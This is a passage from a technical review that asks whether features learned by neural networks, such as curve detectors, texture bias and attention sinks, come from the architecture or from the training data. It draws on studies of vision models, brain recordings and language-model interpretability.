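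One version learned from everyday images. A preprint of the study, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), gives their sources as public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet. Another version learned from satellite images in which each pixel covers 0.6 metres of ground. The last learned from fluorescence microscope images of cells, with separate channels for structures such as the nucleus.

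The researchers compared the models with recordings from people who were looking at photographs. Eight people had provided functional MRI scans, which locate activity precisely, and four had provided magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields and follows activity closely over time. For each model, Raugel and colleagues calculated three scores:

- The encoding score is the correlation between actual brain responses and those predicted by a linear readout of the model.

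- The spatial score measures whether deeper layers best predict brain areas further from the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process visual input.

- The temporal score measures whether deeper layers best predict later activity.

Training improved all three scores with every kind of image, but the model trained on everyday images finished with significantly higher scores than the other two models on each measure (p < 0.001). Its encoding score was higher in every brain area examined, from primary visual cortex to an area in the frontal lobe.

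Encoding scores in this study are small because they average over many brain sites. The largest DINOv3 model, trained on 1.7 billion everyday images, rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards, although its score at the best single site reached 0.45. Among models trained on everyday images, increasing size from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights raised the score only from 0.096 to 0.107.

Raugel and colleagues conclude that statistics shared by all three kinds of image are enough to start forming early visual representations. The improvement in the satellite and cell models supports this, since neither was trained on everyday scenes. But training on everyday images gave an advantage even in primary visual cortex, so the shared statistics don't account for everything there.

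The reason for that advantage is uncertain. Everyday images may teach features that are more like the brain's, but they also resemble the photographs that people saw in the scanner. Features learned from images of cells may have worked poorly only because those photographs were unlike any image in the model's training. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest recording brain responses to other kinds of image. If the satellite model predicted responses to satellite images better than the everyday model did, resemblance between training and test images would be the more likely explanation.

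There was also only one model for each kind of image, so the reported significance can't account for how much scores would vary between training runs of the same model. A difference that is consistent across people and brain areas could still be partly due to chance in training.

Raugel and colleagues also write that model size, amount of training and image type affect the scores both independently and interactively, but their experiment can't show whether the effect of the images depends on the size of the network. They varied image type only in the Large model, and compared sizes only among models trained on everyday images, so they had no small model trained on satellite images, for example. They could see whether training helped more with some images than with others, because they followed the scores during training.

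### Many models compared with the brain

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) covered far more networks in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. They selected 224 existing models and compared groups that differed mainly in one respect. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity almost equally well when other factors were the same, and so did models with different training objectives. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

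This result agrees with the one for DINOv3 and makes it less likely that the effect of images is specific to one model. Mahner and colleagues say earlier research often found both the images and the objective to be more important than architecture. This result agrees with that account on architecture but not on the objective, whose role may depend on which models and measures a study includes.

But architecture could have a small effect on brain prediction and still have a large effect on features. Conwell and colleagues found that many models predicted the brain about equally well despite clear differences in their internal representations. They suggest that the standard methods may be too flexible, a problem that also arose with linear readouts of untrained networks.

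The measure is especially weak for early visual areas, where we would most expect a counterpart to edge detectors. Konkle and Alvarez (2022, *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*) found that untrained networks rivalled trained ones in these areas and clearly fell behind only in later ones. A good score for early areas is therefore poor evidence that a model trained on satellite or cell images has learned edge detectors.

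Brain scores may also not reflect features that depend on a particular kind of image, because Chen and Bonner found that the dimensions most similar to the brain's are those that many networks share. If a model trained on images of cells had an unusual feature for the outline of a nucleus, that feature might barely affect the model's score.

### Counting detectors across image types

Raugel and colleagues did not count curve detectors or high-low frequency detectors in their three models. Counting them would provide much more direct evidence about the Circuits findings. A researcher could compare the models' curve detectors by using identical sparse autoencoders and the same artificial curves for each model, as with InceptionV1 and a transformer. For high-low frequency detectors, the test images would be artificial boundaries between fine and coarse patterns.

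The three kinds of image share many statistics. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in all of them, and all contain edges, whether of a table, a roof or a cell. If all three models had edge detectors, this would show only that such detectors don't depend on everyday objects, not that they form regardless of the images.

Satellite images can help test whether high-low frequency detectors depend on differences in focus. Satellites photograph the ground from so far away that nearly everything should be equally sharp, so their images have little of the blur that separates a nearby hummingbird from its background. They can still show a smooth field next to a wood full of fine detail. If the satellite model had high-low frequency detectors, differences in focus would not be necessary for them, and boundaries between textures might be enough.

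Many cells have rounded outlines at every angle, while roads and roofs in satellite images are often straight. If curves in the images cause curve detectors to form, the model trained on cells should have a complete set, and the model trained on satellite images might have fewer or weaker ones. If both models had equally complete sets, the number of curves in the images would matter less than this explanation implies.

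These comparisons would still involve only one architecture. Henderson and Serences varied the images with convolutional networks, as did Baradad and colleagues, whereas Raugel and colleagues used transformers, and the three studies used different images and measures. Testing whether the effect of the images depends on convolution would also require training a convolutional network on the same everyday, satellite and cell images. That would take six networks, or twelve if each were trained twice to measure how much the counts vary by chance.

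## Is texture bias caused by convolution?

A network has a texture bias if it tends to classify an object by its surface, such as fur or scales, when the object's shape suggests a different class. The study that popularised the idea of texture bias contained evidence that the training images were responsible, but some researchers still attribute the bias to convolution. For example, *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) calls the texture bias of convolutional neural networks (CNNs) "inherent to their convolutional architecture".

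### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that have the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They started with 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 everyday categories. They combined these using style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. Ten people and four networks then classified 1,280 of the combined images. The score ignores any answer that matches neither cue:

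Shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

People scored 95.9% for shape bias, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the architecture in which the Circuits group found curve detectors, and it classified images by texture about twice as often as by shape. All four networks are convolutional, but AlexNet's score was more than double VGG-16's, so convolution alone does not determine the score.

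Geirhos and colleagues then redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This left the objects' shapes largely intact but made texture useless for predicting the label. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The researchers concluded that the texture bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

Another of their experiments suggests why ordinary photographs lead to a texture bias. BagNets are modified ResNet-50s whose units each receive input from only a small square of the image. With squares of 9×9 pixels, the correct label was among a BagNet's top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of stylised ones. An unmodified ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and 79.0%. Small patches are enough to classify many photographs, so training a network only to name the class does little to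 make it learn anything more.

The stylised images show that a convolutional network can have a strong shape bias, but convolution may still contribute to the texture bias that arises from ordinary photographs. To test whether it does, researchers also need a matched network without convolution.

### Augmentation, objective and architecture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version in which attention replaces every convolutional layer, using the same training settings for both. The shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention, so a network can have a strong texture bias without convolution. However, the attention covered only a 7×7 window around each position. The experiment therefore removed convolution's fixed filters but kept its locality, which could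 still be a cause of texture bias.

Hermann and colleagues also tested whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture. They used pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small one. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large letter. Convolution evidently doesn't prevent a network from learning shape when the labels require it.

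The training recipe had a much larger effect than replacing convolution. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 as Hermann and colleagues added one change after another. "Shape answers" and "texture answers" are percentages of the cue-conflict images.

| Change to the recipe | Shape bias (%) | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
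| Distorted colours | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| Augmentation of more images | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
| Training for three times as long | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

These changes raised the shape bias by 42.7 points, while convolution and local attention differed by 3 points. Larger crops probably help because the usual recipe crops photographs to as little as 8% of their area. Such a crop can cut off most of a dog's outline but still show plenty of fur.

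The training objective had a smaller effect. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, using a contrastive method called SimCLR, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary supervised training. But a supervised network trained with SimCLR's augmentation reached 40.4%, so the augmentation probably explains the difference. Hermann and colleagues trained both AlexNet and ResNet-50 with three objectives, and AlexNet's shape bias was 8 to 16 percentage points higher each time. The design of a convolutional network therefore affects its shape bias, even though replacing convolution with local attention made little difference.

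Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training data matter most. But most of their evidence concerns augmentation, which alters the photographs during training without changing which photographs the network learns from. It is therefore stronger evidence that texture bias depends on the training recipe than that it depends on anything particular to ImageNet.

### The early transformer studies

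Two 2021 studies, one by Muzammal Naseer and colleagues and one by Shikhar Tuli and colleagues, compared vision transformers with convolutional networks. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites both for the claim that transformers have a weaker texture bias because their attention is global. That claim would be compatible with the result for local attention, since global attention can relate distant parts of an outline in a single layer.

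But vision transformers are usually trained for longer and with heavier augmentation, which could also explain the difference. Hermann and colleagues had shown that such training changes can raise a ResNet-50's shape bias by over 40 points, so a transformer could have a higher shape bias than an older ResNet even if attention contributed nothing.

In the more closely matched comparison of ConvNeXt and a plain transformer, the transformer relied more on shape, but ConvNeXt did in the larger CLIP models. If global attention reliably produced a shape bias, the transformer should have relied more on shape there too. A more direct test would train the same transformer with the same recipe, once with global attention and once with attention restricted to small windows.

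### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict test exaggerates the texture bias, and make three criticisms of its design. The "texture" in the images also contains colours and pieces of shape, such as parts of chairs in a chair texture. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from every position receives more evidence for the texture class. People answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have encouraged them to choose shape.

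The icons could have raised only the human score. The other two problems could have lowered every network's shape bias, but they don't easily explain why the same ResNet-50 scored so differently after training with a new recipe, because the test images stayed the same.

Instead of setting two cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. They used 50 pictures from each of 16 categories, mostly pictures that a ResNet50 had recognised with high confidence. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the squares. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid. They smoothed texture with a filter that mostly preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. They then calculated

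Relative accuracy = accuracy on altered pictures / accuracy on original pictures

The table gives the results as percentages for twenty people and a selection of the networks.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic recipe | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern recipe | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
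| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ConvMixer | 92.0 | 43.7 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet50 trained with a basic recipe kept about 80% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. A modern training recipe raised that 28% to 62% with the same architecture. The supervised vision transformer reached 64%, so these results give little sign that attention makes a network rely on shape differently. The CLIP transformer, which learned from captions, came closest to people.

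The comparison between shape and texture in these results is uneven. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained at similar settings. Smoothing left about 52% of the measured texture, whereas shuffling a 6×6 grid left only about 18% of the measured shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling because shuffling removes more information. This makes the experiment better evidence about how networks differ than about whether any one network relies more on shape or texture.

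Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from a shuffled picture onto the intact one. With an 8×8 grid, these lines alone reduced the basic ResNet50's score to 54%, while ConvNeXtV2 still scored 91%. Actual shuffling reduced the scores to 7% and 35%, respectively. False edges can't explain the whole loss, but ConvNeXtV2's advantage may come partly from tolerating them better.

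This tolerance could come from CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and so creates false edges throughout training. In the recipes that Burgert and colleagues compiled, all eight networks that kept more than 43% of their accuracy under the 6×6 shuffle had trained with CutMix, and the four that kept less had not. The networks also differed in size, architecture and training data, so this doesn't prove that CutMix was responsible. Training one architecture with and without CutMix would be an easy test.

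The percentages also depend on how one counts a correct answer. Burgert and colleagues required a network to give the right category a probability above 0.5. When they required only that the right category rank highest, the basic ResNet50's figure for local shape rose from 28% to 36% and ConvNeXtV2's from 65% to 75%, but the order of the networks stayed the same.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

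The type of image matters too. In another experiment, Burgert and colleagues kept the ResNet50 architecture and trained it on five collections each of photographs, medical images, and satellite and aerial images. They used only random cropping and horizontal flipping as augmentation.

The models for photographs lost the most accuracy when shuffling disrupted local shape, and much less when the pictures were smoothed or turned grey. Colour can help with medical diagnosis, and removing it considerably reduced accuracy on all the medical collections except one of chest images that were already grey. The satellite models depended most on texture, and smoothing reduced their accuracy on all five collections. Removing colour also made them less accurate, while shuffling affected them less than it did the models for photographs.

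The architecture stayed the same, so convolution cannot explain these differences. But the labels, the test images and some training settings changed along with the training images. A picture of farmland may have no distinctive outline to disrupt, so a satellite model could lose little accuracy under shuffling even if it detected outlines well.

A further comparison by Burgert and colleagues partly avoids this problem. They trained satellite models that started from weights learned on ImageNet. Compared with models trained only on satellite images, these lost up to 20% less accuracy after smoothing or colour removal, and up to 7% more after shuffling. Both sets of models used the same satellite images and labels, so the earlier training on photographs probably caused at least part of the shift towards shape.

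The choice of labels can affect how much a network relies on texture, even when all the images are photographs. With 16 broad categories, the basic ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average was 62%, and the classes that depended most on texture included a breed of retriever. Dividing dogs into breeds makes fur more informative, as Hermann and colleagues had suggested. However, the pictures in the 16-category test were unusually easy to recognise, which could explain some of the gap.

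### What the shape-bias ratio hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to name both the shape and the texture in images from the cue-conflict test. People identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Trouble recognising the textures may therefore partly explain why people strongly preferred shape in the original test.

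Another problem is that the formula for shape bias doesn't reflect how many cues a network recognises. A network that gives the shape answer for 8% of the images and the texture answer for 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that gives them for 80% and 20% has the same shape bias, although it recognises ten times as many cues. The ratio can even rise while a network gets worse at recognising shape, if its recognition of texture declines more.

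To measure the two abilities separately, Kim and colleagues made one set of pictures containing only white outlines on black and another containing only rearranged pieces of surface. They scored each set as

Sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

where N is the number of pictures and rᵢ is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels. A correct first choice scores 1, a second choice 0.5 and a hundredth choice 0.01.

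The two methods can give opposite results. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its images. One of its stronger forms raised a ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 74%, but lowered the network's sensitivity to shape from 0.56 to 0.43 and to texture from 0.57 to 0.50. On this evidence, the network did not get better at recognising shapes, even though its shape bias rose.

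A low score on the new test could reflect unfamiliar images as well as insensitivity to shape, because white outlines look very unlike photographs. Kim and colleagues validated the test partly by showing that shape preference rose after forms of training they expected to increase it, and they criticised the test by Burgert and colleagues for not showing the same pattern. This argument is convincing only if those expectations are correct.

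Kim and colleagues tested both convolutional networks and transformers but declined to compare the two families, because the transformers were trained with additional augmentation. Their results support this caution, since which architecture scores higher depends on how the ResNet-50 was trained. A ResNet-50 trained only with random crops had a shape sensitivity of 0.56, a plain base-size transformer had 0.72, and a ResNet-50 trained with one modern recipe had 0.85.

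### Where the design still matters

Architecture may still matter, even though the training recipe has a strong effect. ConvMixer, a convolutional network that begins by dividing the image into patches, was trained with CutMix and other modern augmentation but kept only 44% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. This suggests that modern augmentation isn't always enough, although ConvMixer trained for 150 passes through the data, compared with 600 for the modern ResNet50.

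EfficientNet kept only 24%, but this is weaker evidence for an effect of design. It was trained without CutMix and on images 456 pixels wide, about twice the width of the test pictures. It was also less accurate than most of the other networks on the original pictures.

Of the design choices, the size of the receptive field has the clearest effect. Kim and colleagues compared convolutional networks trained with the same simple augmentation. Shape sensitivity was 0.05 for a BagNet with a receptive field of 9 pixels, 0.10 with 17 pixels and 0.24 with 33 pixels, compared with 0.56 for ResNet-50. The BagNets' texture sensitivity, between 0.72 and 0.80, was higher than ResNet-50's.

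A unit that receives input from only 9 pixels cannot detect the outline of a cat, whatever images it is trained on. Restricting every unit in a network to a small region can therefore make the network rely heavily on texture. But ordinary convolutional networks combine small regions into larger ones, and ResNet-50's receptive field is wider than the whole image.

Across all the convolutional networks, those with larger receptive fields tended to be more sensitive to shape (rank correlation 0.94). This is less informative than the BagNet comparison because the networks with the largest fields also tended to be deeper. Once the field covers the whole image, enlarging it doesn't take in any more of the outline, so depth or another aspect of the design may explain the trend beyond that point.

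Sawada and colleagues tried to produce a shape bias by changing only the max-pooling step of a trained network. They kept all the convolutional weights fixed and spread out the positions that each pooling window compares, so the window covers a larger area. They then trained a new final layer on each of six small image collections.

Accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.4% on silhouettes and from 84.7% to 86.4% on traffic signs. It fell slightly on sketches and cartoon faces, by 3.7 points on textures, and from 71.5% to 58.7% on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues interpret this pattern as a shift towards shape, but they didn't run a cue-conflict test. Changing the pooling also gives later layers inputs they never trained on, which could have made the network worse at fine distinctions in general. A simple shift towards shape doesn't easily explain the small loss on sketches, which have almost no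 texture.

### Why texture-biased networks can have curve detectors

The papers by Geirhos and colleagues and by Burgert and colleagues have contradictory titles, but their measurements can both be right. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each class. In a photograph of a cat, the shape contributes 2 points to "cat" and the fur contributes 3, while the best wrong answer has 1 point. "Cat" still wins if we remove the fur (2 to 1) or the shape (3 to 1). But if we replace the fur with elephant skin that contributes 3 points to "elephant", then "elephant" wins 3 to 2.

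This network would have a shape bias of zero if forced to choose between shape and texture, even though it can classify the original photograph without its texture. A forced choice shows which cue is stronger when the two disagree, but testing whether the network needs a cue means removing it.

Neither test directly measures what the network represents. To investigate that, Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or texture of cue-conflict images from a network's internal activity. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified shape 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6% of the time, where chance was 6.25%. Using ResNet-50's activity just before the final pooling step, they identified shape 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9% of the time. Both networks usually classified the images by texture, although their internal activity clearly contained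 information about shape.

Accuracy for shape fell across ResNet-50's global average pooling and through AlexNet's fully connected layers. Some of the texture bias may therefore arise late in the network, after the layers where researchers have found curve detectors. Like the linear readouts of untrained networks, these results don't show that particular shape detectors exist.

A low shape bias does not contradict the evidence for curve detectors, which comes from the Circuits group's tests of individual neurons and their weights. The group found curve detectors in AlexNet (shape bias 43%), InceptionV1 (31%) and VGG19 (the similar VGG-16 had 17%). Curve detectors might also contribute to texture decisions, since scales and curly fur contain many small curves. Disabling InceptionV1's curve detectors and repeating the cue-conflict test would show whether its shape answers depend on them more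 than its texture answers do.

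## What follows for universality claims about language models?

InceptionV1's curve detectors are informative about another network only if that network shares whatever caused them. Most language models are transformers that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Unlike InceptionV1, they don't use convolution or train on photographs, so whether a finding about InceptionV1 carries over to them depends on its cause.

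### A rule for carrying findings across

If the data cause a feature, other architectures trained on the same data should also learn it, but a network trained on different data may not. If the architecture causes the feature, networks with that architecture should learn it even from a new kind of data. The table also covers features that need both the data and the architecture.

| What the feature requires | New architecture, same data | Same architecture, new kind of data |
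|---|---|---|
| Something in the data | Recurs | Recurs only if the new data have it too |
| Something in the architecture | Recurs only if the new architecture has it too | Recurs |
| Both | Recurs only if the new architecture has its part | Recurs only if the new data have their part |

Convolutional networks and transformers both develop curve detectors when they learn from photographs, so the photographs are probably the more important cause. Text has no curved boundaries, so finding curve detectors throughout vision networks predicts very little about the features of a language model. Oddities caused by the transformer architecture should be more likely to appear in both vision and language models, because both use nearly the same attention.

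The rule can fail because different kinds of data can share abstract statistics. Photographs and text, for example, both contain a few very common things and many rare ones. A feature found in both vision and language models could come from such a shared statistic, so its recurrence doesn't prove that the architecture causes it. Better evidence would be that the feature disappears when researchers change the architecture but keep the data the same.

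Vision and language transformers both have position features, but these are an easy test of universality because designers usually supply the position information. The unusually large vectors that form inside many transformers are a harder test because nobody designed them.

### Large vectors and attention sinks

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied the vision transformer DINOv2. In its largest version, most patches had an output vector with a norm (length, √Σxᵢ²) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm patches emerged around the 15th of 40 layers. They appeared only after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They were usually in uniform background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

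Darcet and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the vectors of single patches. The classifiers identified a patch's position 22.8% of the time from a high-norm vector, compared with 41.7% from an ordinary one. But high-norm vectors were much better for identifying the subject of the whole picture. On aircraft photographs, accuracy was 79.1% with a high-norm vector and 17.1% with an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they added a few extra learned inputs, called registers, and retrained the network, the high-norm vectors disappeared from the patches.

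Language models have a similar oddity. A transformer computes attention in parallel units called heads, and many heads in a language model give most of their attention to the first token (a token is a piece of text or, in a vision model, an image patch). Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It often also has massive activations, which are a few numbers in its vector that are far larger than the rest. It hardly matters which token comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put each vocabulary item first in turn in seven language models, and more than 98% of the items produced massive activations there (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*).

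One explanation for sinks begins with softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to one. A head with nothing useful to add should output zero, but it can't set all its weights to zero. It can instead give nearly all the weight to a token whose value vector v (the vector that attention mixes in) is close to zero. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, derive how small that vector must be. If the sink receives a weight of at least 1 − ε, the output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then

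‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink's weight is 0.95, the output is no longer than 0.1 and the value vectors are no longer than 10, the sink's value vector can't be longer than 0.63.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks make a sink unavoidable. The task it analyses is to output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero at every other position. To do this with almost no error, a one-layer softmax network must give nearly all its attention to the first token at every position except the trigger. A network whose attention weights don't have to add up to one can do the same task without a sink. The tokens in the proof carry random numbers, so the result doesn't depend on language, but it does assume a fixed first token that all later positions can attend to.

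Language models trained on text behave as this explanation predicts. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) gives each model a score that is roughly the percentage of its attention heads that concentrate on the first token. The score was 18.18% for a softmax model and 0.44% for a model with sigmoid weights, which need not add up to one, although the sigmoid figure relied on a substitute measure of attention. Rescaling the sigmoid weights to add up to one raised the score to 30.24%. All three models predicted text about equally well, so the difference is very likely due to the normalisation.

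### Do the two oddities share a cause?

The best evidence that massive activations play the same role in language and vision models comes from similar interventions on both. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that replacing these activations with their average values hardly affects a language model's performance. The same was true of a CLIP vision transformer, but setting the activations to zero significantly reduced its accuracy. In both models, the activations seem to act as a constant that the network needs regardless of the input. Giving the attention heads of a small GPT-2 language model their own learned constants made the massive activations disappear, with no loss of performance.

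One experiment fits poorly with the idea that high-norm patches store information about the image. In DINOv2 with registers, researchers replaced every register's activity in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.3% to 86.2% in the Large model and stayed at 87.0% in the largest one, so the registers can't have carried much that the network needed for this task. A linear classifier may still find information about the image in a high-norm patch, but that shows only that the information is present, not that later layers use it. The test covered only classification, and other tasks might depend on what the registers hold.

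Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink in one vision transformer, DINOv2. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as the softmax explanation predicts. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same update to every patch. The two kinds look alike in a map of attention weights. Registers took over most of the attention but still included both kinds. An update that is the same for every patch could also be much the same for every image, which would make it another constant. There is some evidence for this, because replacing one such sink's vector with another sink's did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary vector.

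Large activations and attention sinks can also occur separately. Sun and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 7-billion-weight language model on the same text, usually changing one setting at a time. The table shows some results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The sink ratio is another measure of how many heads focus on a sink.

| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
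|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Heads of size 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1 | 291 |
| Gate that can switch off attention output | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
| Training only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |

The sinks almost vanished with the gate, which gives a head another way to output nothing. Changing the normalisation greatly reduced the largest activations but left the sinks in place. The last row is the hardest to explain by architecture alone, because the architecture and the text were the same as in the baseline, yet the sink ratio fell by more than two thirds when predictions early in a sequence no longer counted. Sun and colleagues suggest that sinks help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

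Training matters in vision transformers as well. The original DINO has no high-norm patches, and *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found no massive activations in a transformer trained to fill in missing parts of images, although CLIP and DINOv2 models of the same size had them. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found high-norm patches in some small models too, so size isn't the deciding factor. In a Swin transformer, high-norm vectors reconstructed pixels better than ordinary ones did, the reverse of what Darcet and colleagues had found. Baxevanakis and colleagues still regard the origin of these patches as an open question. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies neurons that create the patches and edits those neurons' activity in a trained network. This locates the immediate source of the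 patches but doesn't explain why training produced it.

Large vectors also form in networks without softmax attention, so softmax can't be necessary for them in general. Vision Mamba processes an image as a sequence and carries information forward in a running state, with gates that control how much each patch changes that state. *Mamba-R* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found high-norm background patches in it, even in the smallest version, with average norms above 4,000 in a late layer. *Norm or Direction?* (Yu and Park, 2026) removed the scanning step from a related network, VMamba, and retrained it, but its largest vectors still tended to lie in the background. In MambaOut, a convolutional network trained on the same photographs, the largest vectors lay on the main object, so the photographs alone don't determine where large vectors form. However, VMamba's norms varied smoothly, without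 the separate group of outliers seen in DINOv2, so this may be a different phenomenon.

Mamba language models also have a counterpart to attention sinks. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, report that the gates respond unusually strongly to the start of a text and to line breaks. They consider this mechanism distinct from an attention sink because the gates, unlike attention weights, don't have to add up to one. Even among transformers, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that sinks must arise in several ways, since each part of GPT-2's mechanism is missing from some other model that still has sinks.

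Softmax attention is probably one reason both vision and language models develop attention sinks, but it doesn't lead them to the same circuit. The data and the training objective help determine whether and where sinks form. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, contrasts the first-token sinks of language models with the redundant patches that serve as sinks in vision transformers. Both are convenient places to hold a constant, because every later token in a text can attend to the first one, and a patch of plain sky has little content to lose. Under the rule, attention sinks belong in the row for features that need both architecture and data, with the training objective as a further condition.

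### Language models repeat the original confound

Most language models that researchers compare are transformers trained on overlapping collections of text, much of it from the web. If two of them share a feature, the cause could be attention, the text or both, just as with AlexNet and InceptionV1.

Comparing models that differ only in their random starting weights doesn't solve this, but it shows how much chance contributes. Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models this way in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across the models. This may be partly because the models spread the same features over different neurons, as superposition would allow. Either way, if two models with different architectures share few neurons, the difference in architecture may not be the reason.

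*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion weights decide which of two numbers is larger. Models in the Qwen family used very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads supplied the relevant signal. Models in other families were also accurate, but in them the information emerged much earlier and was spread over many components. This is good evidence that the same behaviour doesn't require the same circuit. It doesn't show why the families differ, because each has its own training text, training recipe and way of splitting numbers into tokens. The cause of the similarity within Qwen is just as unclear, particularly if some of the smaller models were trained on a larger one's outputs.

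*Test, then Route* (2026) reports more agreement for another task, following a rule of the form "if this condition holds, answer one way, otherwise another". Two Gemma models tested the condition 57% and 63% of the way through their layers, and a Qwen model did so at a comparable depth. The result held for prompts in six human languages, but this varied only the prompts, not the training text. *What, Where, and How* (2026) instead finds that the layers representing code structure come early in a DeepSeek code model and late in a Qwen code model. The paper argues for answering separately which concepts models represent and where they represent them, because a single verdict on universality hides such differences.

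Two circuits can also differ because they were found by different methods. Jiang and Zhang used two methods to select sets of heads in a Mamba-2 model. The sets shared only 13 of 254 heads, yet disabling either one did comparable damage to predictions just after the start of a text. If two teams each found one of these sets, they could conclude that two identical models used different circuits. Studies that compare model families therefore need to check how much their results vary within a single model.

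### Evidence that varies the architecture or the data

*Towards Universality* compares a transformer with Mamba, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same text. It reports mostly similar features and similar circuits for induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B the next time A appears. However, Mamba writes information about a token into its state one position late. Apparently, the text or the task of predicting it can lead to the same algorithm in two architectures, while the architecture affects how the network carries it out. This study is the closest language research has come to the comparison of InceptionV1 with a vision transformer, and it has the advantage of matched training data.

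In-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights, seems to depend on both architecture and data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained networks on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. Transformers developed the ability when the same characters tended to cluster within a sequence and many characters were rare, as many words are in text. Recurrent networks trained on the same sequences did not. Since the ability appeared only when the architecture and the data were both right, we can't say how much of it came from each.

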